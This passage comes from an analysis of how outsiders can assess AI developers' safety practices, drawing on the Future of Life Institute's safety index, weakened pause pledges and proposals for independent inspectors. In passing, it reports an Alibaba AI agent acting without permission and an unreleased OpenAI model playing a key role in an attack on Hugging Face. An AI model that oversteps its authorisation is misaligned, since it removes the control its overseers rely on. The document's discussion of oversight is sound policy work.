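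Elsewhere the experts decided for themselves how to treat missing evidence, and they differed. In governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.AI and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation, though all three companies still failed. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

A ranking could instead publish a range. Suppose a policy has 30 features worth up to 10 points each, and outsiders can see only six of them, which score 8 on average. The policy's overall average would be 1.6 if every hidden feature scored zero and 9.6 if every one scored 10. Publishing the score as "1.6 to 9.6" would show readers how little the available evidence narrows it down.

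Zero is still a reasonable score for a company that publishes no whistleblowing policy, since publishing one has almost no downside. A range of scores would be fairer when a company withholds details of its jailbreak tests, which might help attackers.

Answering the survey can also hurt a company. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. It was also the only company to explain how outside testing fitted in with internal use, and it said the testing finished only after many employees had been using the model for some time. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the model's risks before broad internal use. A company that did the same thing but didn't disclose it would have avoided that criticism.

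Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators provide little evidence about a model. One is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Z.AI's chief executive signed it, and no leader of the other eight companies did. His signature is evidence of his opinions, but it gave outsiders no results from safety tests of GLM-5.2.

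### Does the index suit open-weight developers?

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told AFP that the index's framework does not suit its way of developing AI. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that he was disappointed to see Mistral come last. He said the Institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. The Institute gives credit for publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation, but people who download a model can write their own. The Institute also scores developers on whether they stop users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Open-weight developers will usually do badly on this, but the low mark is fair because the danger is real.

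The objection does not explain most of Mistral's result. A company that publishes weights can still test for dangerous abilities, protect whistleblowers and write a safety framework. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Mistral promised to publish such a framework, but it had not done so by June 2026. It also did badly on the safety benchmarks, while Alibaba and Z.AI, which publish weights too, did much better.

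Tegmark's reply does not address whether the criteria are fair, since a company can ignore a survey and still be right that its questions are badly chosen. But by not answering the survey, Mistral gave up its best chance to describe what an open-weight developer does instead.

### What two other scorecards measure

Researchers at Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks whether developers disclose 100 specific kinds of information about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company can score well by accurately describing a careless practice, so the index is a poor guide to safety but a good measure of how much information outsiders have to judge developers by. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers disclosed less in 2025 than the year before.

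*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers only written policies. It uses 65 criteria to score twelve companies' frameworks on how each company plans to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and to assign responsibility for them. The scores range from 8 to 35 per cent. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for its Safety Frameworks domain but has its own experts do the grading. Neither exercise can establish whether employees follow the policy when a launch date is near. The study also cannot score companies without a framework, such as DeepSeek or Mistral.

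### Four ways of being quiet

The companies described as "quiet" have little in common. Google answered the Institute's survey and publishes model cards, but it gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected partners when it announced the model on 30 September 2026, so most outsiders could read about the model before they could test it. xAI and DeepSeek release their models widely but explain little about them. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has released nothing.

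| Developer | What outsiders can test without its help | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google, with Gemini 4 Argon | Nothing, until Google admits them or widens access | How the model behaves, and whether the choice of partners fits the danger |
| xAI | The hosted model with its safeguards | What its internal tests found before release |
| DeepSeek | The weights, including versions with the refusals removed | Whether it tested for dangerous abilities at all |
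| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing | Everything, including how capable its models are |

Restricted access can be the careful choice, as it arguably was for Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting Argon keeps the public from misusing it, but also from finding its faults, so Google has more reason to publish its test results early than a company whose model anyone can try. The partners with access can't fully replace the public, because they may have signed confidentiality agreements and may want to keep their access.

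xAI is more open than Google in one respect. The Future of Life Institute credits it with publishing the full system prompts for several Grok products, while Google and OpenAI publish none for their deployed models. xAI began doing so after two unauthorised changes to the prompt in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. Anyone can now read what xAI tells the model to do, though the public collection had last changed in December 2025 when the Institute checked it.

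Outsiders can partly make up for DeepSeek's silence by testing its models themselves. The Institute found no mention of biological or hacking risks in DeepSeek's documents for V4, but Britain's AI Security Institute was able to download V4-Pro and measure its hacking skills. The results came after the release, when nobody could recall the weights. They help people defend themselves, but they cannot show that DeepSeek knew the risk when it published.

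DeepSeek may also give Chinese officials information that it doesn't share with the public. Chinese rules require companies to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering some services. The Institute gives its experts a summary of these rules so that they don't mistake differences between legal systems for a company's indifference to safety. But as of June 2026, no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the most severe risks from advanced AI, so registration was weak evidence that anyone had checked for them.

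The Institute does not rank Safe Superintelligence because it selects companies by the models they have deployed. Safe Superintelligence also does not have to file the reports that the law requires when a model is released. Because it sells nothing, its revenue is probably below the level at which California's duties for large developers begin. Customers cannot misuse a model they have never had, but an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, so a company without a product is not necessarily safe. This evidence does not justify giving Safe Superintelligence any grade, high or low.

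### What can outsiders learn without the developer's help?

Independent tests are the best substitute for a developer's own report. They work for open-weight models and for any hosted model that a tester can pay to use, as Microsoft's unflattering results for Grok 4 showed. However, tests of how a model behaves now can't show what the company knew at launch, which matters for judging how careful it was.

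Incidents reveal failures that a company would rather not advertise, but the number of incidents depends on the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and 20 documented cases of serious harm, and another has a million users and one case. The larger company will attract far more lawsuits and headlines, although its rate of harm per user is 50 times lower. How a company responds to incidents is often more informative than how many it has. In one incident at Alibaba, an AI agent acted without permission, and the Institute's experts credited the company with handling it properly.

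Legal filings can contradict a company's public image. As late as May 2025, xAI described itself in court as a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to serve the public as well as its shareholders. It later emerged that xAI had already given up that status. Filings also contain unproven allegations. A Google employee in Britain claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims in 2026.

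Staff accounts describe things outsiders cannot see, which makes them both valuable and hard to check. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. These facts are on record, but they do not settle whether her opposition led to her dismissal.

A lack of complaints is hard to interpret too. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that bars its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Former employees who see this may decide to say nothing. Laws in California and Illinois now protect employees of AI developers who report a serious danger to the authorities. They also require an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised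 them. These protections are most useful at companies that disclose little, where employees may be the only people who know that something is wrong.

### The opposite mistake: rewarding promises

If outsiders punish silence, companies can respond by making promises, which is easier than changing what they do. Several developers, for example, pledged to pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but by June 2026 four of the five companies in the index with published safety frameworks had weakened or dropped such a pledge.

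| Company | What happened to the pledge, according to the Institute's report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced a commitment to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | It left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | It effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | It retreated from its pause commitments |

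xAI is the fifth company. The experts found that its thresholds did not bind it either, because nobody had a defined power to act on them.

Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the same month its employees started using Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, and the policy never covered hacking by users. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a rule that the company can rewrite just as a stronger model arrives.

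Anthropic's argument against stopping while competitors continue applied equally when the company made its original promise. Anyone who gave Anthropic credit for that promise was rewarding a commitment it would not keep under competitive pressure.

One of the Institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for Safety Frameworks, a B-, and kept its overall C+ from the previous edition. Mistral, which never published a framework, got an F. The grades seem to reward companies for making pledges, even ones they later weaken. But penalizing a company more for weakening a pledge than for never making one could be worse, because it would give companies a reason to promise nothing.

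A grader could avoid both problems by marking only what the current text obliges the company to do and recording broken or weakened promises separately. Readers could use that record to judge how much to trust the company's next pledge. After four retreats among five companies, they have strong reason to doubt a new unconditional promise to pause.

Russell goes further, saying in a quote on the Future of Life Institute's web page for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised policies permit companies to continue under some conditions, which does not establish that they plan to do this, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three months later despite its weaker pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the voluntary system has begun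 to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind also endorsed the option of a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would start or end the pause. Such statements may help governments negotiate an agreement, but they are weak evidence of care, because a company that expected no agreement could make them without giving anything up.

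### Inspectors instead of guesses

Outsiders would have to guess less if independent inspectors had access to the companies. According to the Institute's report, almost no company has its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. Three arrangements from 2026 could improve on this, and they differ in who can refuse an inspection.

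Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company. Amodei proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Unlike testers who get a week with a nearly finished model, an evaluator present throughout development could examine models the company never releases and ask in advance whether a hacking test is properly isolated. But the evaluator's access and freedom to publish depend on an agreement that the company could end. The two companies that volunteered are also among the developers that already disclose the most.

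Among the developers that say little, xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, but DeepSeek, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence did not. The other signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. All six promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No law enforces the accord, so a company that limits what the auditor sees or publishes risks only embarrassment.

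An audit of internal controls is also limited, because it checks only whether the company followed its own procedures. Suppose a developer trains a model that is too dangerous for its safeguards and doesn't pause. If its policy requires a pause, an auditor will report a violation. If the policy only requires managers to consider a pause, the auditor may find minutes showing that they did and report no violation, even though the model is just as dangerous. So an auditor also needs the authority to judge whether the procedures are adequate, and enough technical access to test the model.

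State law is the only one of the three that a company cannot decline. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to the Institute's report, and a public report at release, much as California's SB 53 does. If a law required only a report, a company could comply by truthfully writing that no outsiders were involved. An audit requirement prevents this, though the Institute's experts warn that it will achieve little if regulators treat it as a formality. A state would also struggle to enforce it against a company in China that publishes weights for anyone to download.

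Whichever arrangement applies, the inspector can keep test prompts, unrepaired flaws and trade secrets confidential, but should be free to publish at least the following:

- which models they examined, including unreleased ones, and between which dates
- which records or tests the company refused them
- who paid them, and who could have dismissed them
- whether they think the safeguards are adequate, and whether the company changed their report

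These facts would let graders treat a company that withholds its jailbreak tests but admits an independent inspector differently from one that withholds everything.
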